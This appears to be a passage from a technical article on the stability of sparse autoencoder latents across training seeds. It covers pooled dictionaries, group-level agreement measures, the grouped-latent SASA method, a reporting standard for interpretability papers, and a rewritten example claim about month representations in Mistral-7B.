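The pooled dictionary that Gerasimov and colleagues built from the most recurrent atoms lost almost no explained variance. To remove near-duplicates, they went through the runs in turn and kept each atom whose cosine with every atom kept so far was below 0.7. A modest number of source runs was enough for stable atoms to dominate the dictionary. Its latents were slightly easier to explain than those of a standard SAE (0.850 against 0.818) but did slightly worse on a benchmark of targeted interventions (0.090 against 0.107).

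The main drawback is having to train several SAEs to get one. Gerasimov and colleagues used less compute by changing the training objective of a single SAE, giving more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little. This could reduce the share of unstable latents, but explained variance fell substantially, and by more than it did with several SAEs.

Pooling can also make an arbitrary choice look like a finding. In a round plane, every direction lies within 45 degrees of one of the first run's four atoms, so the procedure discards all the later runs' atoms as duplicates. It keeps the first run's arbitrary axes and counts them as recurring in every run. It also keeps any distortion that the runs share. Tuning can also undo part of the selection, since some atoms moved towards directions that recur less often. A stricter test would build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets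 of seeds and compare them.

### Reporting what the dictionaries share

If planted data do not support any selection rule, it is safer to report quantities that do not depend on the choice of dictionary. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that a description of an unstable latent need not transfer to another run. It also points out that some freedom can remain within a group of latents that fire together, which makes the group a better unit to report. A group's contribution to the reconstruction is

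g(x) = sum of hᵢ(x)bᵢ over the latents i in the group.

If the reconstruction is exact, g does not change when we rotate the axes of a subspace or move part of a parent's direction into a child's atom. For corresponding groups in two runs, one can compute

agreement = 1 − (mean of ‖g(x) − g′(x)‖²) / (mean of ‖g(x)‖²).

This equals 1 if the contributions are the same on every input. It is stricter than the overlap between the groups' spans, because two groups can span the same subspace and still respond to different inputs.

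What to report depends on the structure:

- For a subspace, report its dimension and the projection VVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span it. As with PCA, the projection is the same for every choice of axes.
- For a tiled curve, report its shape and the order of points along it, but not where one latent's stretch ends. With eight tiles on a circle and one active latent, two runs offset by half a tile place every input 22.5 degrees apart, so finer claims about position depend on the seed.
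- For nested concepts, report the parent and its children as a family, with their joint contribution. Whether the "dog" latent fires on border collies depends on t, so leave that out.

The corresponding group of latents in another run is easier to find by comparing activations than by cosine similarity. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* records a latent's activations on a fixed set of inputs, then selects from each other run up to eight latents whose activations have an absolute correlation of at least 0.15 with the recorded ones. The maximum group size and the correlation threshold are also choices, so one should vary both before concluding that two runs do not share a subspace.

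Families of latents need a further check, because a latent that fires on a fifth of all tokens can look like the parent of almost any other latent. Cao and colleagues train a linear classifier to detect the child's concept, then require both the parent's and the child's atoms to point towards the classifier's direction.

### Dictionaries with grouped latents

Dalili and Mahdavi build the groups into the SAE. The subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) divides the latents into groups of equal size and keeps the few groups whose codes have the largest norms. Within an active group, any number of latents can be nonzero, and they can be positive or negative. The loss also penalises the sum of the singular values of DₖEₖ, where Eₖ and Dₖ are the parts of the encoder and decoder that belong to group k. This penalty discourages a group from using more dimensions than it needs.

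They prove that if a single feature is spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace, only one group may be active, and the penalty is small enough, every best solution uses one group that spans the subspace. Splitting the sphere between two groups gives a higher loss, because each part still varies in every direction and the penalty for the full subspace applies twice. The product DₖEₖ is unique apart from the group's index, but its factors are not. The objective determines the subspace but not its axes, which the data don't determine either. The theorem does not cover cases where several features are active at once.

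On GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA with 4,096 groups of six latents, 20 of them active per token. The results are averages over three seeds:

- SASA failed to recover 1.3% of the model's predictive performance, about three times as much as TopK (0.4%).
- Absorption in families such as weekdays and countries averaged 23.9%, compared with 46.4% for the best ordinary design.
- A classifier that read one group could tell which member of a family was present 86.2% of the time. With up to six ordinary latents, the best result was 68.9%.
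- Automatic explanations predicted a group's activity slightly less well, at 83.2% compared with 86.3% to 88.4%.

Most of these scores vary little across seeds, but the groups themselves may still differ between runs. Comparing the products DₖEₖ between runs would test this directly.

A group can also represent more than one feature. One group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the group. In synthetic data, groups that corresponded to one-dimensional features had an effective rank of 7.1 without the penalty and 4.2 with it, which is still well above one. A group's dimension can therefore be much larger than that of the feature it represents.

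### A short reporting standard

A paper that relies on SAE latents should let readers judge which results would change with the seed. Five items are enough for most purposes:

1. The number of runs, what differed between them, and how well their dictionaries agreed before training. The last figure exposes shared starting points. When Wang and colleagues used the same initial weights on two different text collections, the order of the atoms stayed almost identical, probably because the later atoms had hardly moved.
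2. The matching rule, the threshold, and whether the cosines are absolute. Give both the share of matched latents and the mean cosine, for live latents only, with the values expected by chance.
3. The agreement of the codes. This can be the overlap of active sets for matched atoms, or the correlation between latent values, which Wang and colleagues also use to match latents directly.
4. The held-out loss of every run, with its sampling error.
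5. For each main claim, the number of runs in which it holds. Repeat the whole analysis in each run, including the label and any intervention, instead of inferring the result from a matching atom.

The number of runs limits what one can say about a single latent. If a latent has a match in all of N other runs, we can rule out reappearance probabilities below

0.05^(1/N)

with 95% confidence. With two other runs, this lower limit is only 22%. It rises to 55% with five and 74% with ten, and it takes 59 to reach 95%. Two or three runs are enough for an average over thousands of latents, but a paper whose argument depends on one latent needs at least five others.

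### Rewriting a claim about one latent

Suppose that an SAE on layer 8 of Mistral-7B has a latent that fires on March, April and May. **This latent and the comparison between seeds below are invented, but the effects on Mistral's predictions are measurements by Dalili and Mahdavi.** A first draft might claim:

> Latent 2,310 is the model's feature for spring months, and the model uses it to predict the names of months.

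In a second run, the closest latent fires on April, May and June. Its atom has a cosine of 0.9 with the original, so the two count as a match, but the label "spring" no longer fits. The other month latents also cover different parts of the year in the two runs. But the two groups of month latents span nearly the same subspace and make similar contributions.

The intervention should therefore target the subspace instead of the atom, replacing x with x − VVᵀx. Dalili and Mahdavi did this with the subspace of a SASA group selected for months. The total probability of month names fell from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing the subspace of a different concept only lowered it to 84.7%. The average codes for the months also formed a ring in calendar order within one group. The claim becomes:

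At layer 8 of Mistral-7B, a low-dimensional subspace holds the months in calendar order. Removing it lowers the probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. In five other runs, the corresponding subspaces overlap with it by at least 0.9, and removing them has a similar effect. However, the months that activate each latent vary between runs.

Spring is not part of the new claim. Someone who needs a direction for spring can define it as the average activation for March, April and May minus the average for the other months. That direction does not depend on the dictionary. If each run had instead learned one latent per month, with matching atoms and active sets, there would be no reason to give up claims about single latents.
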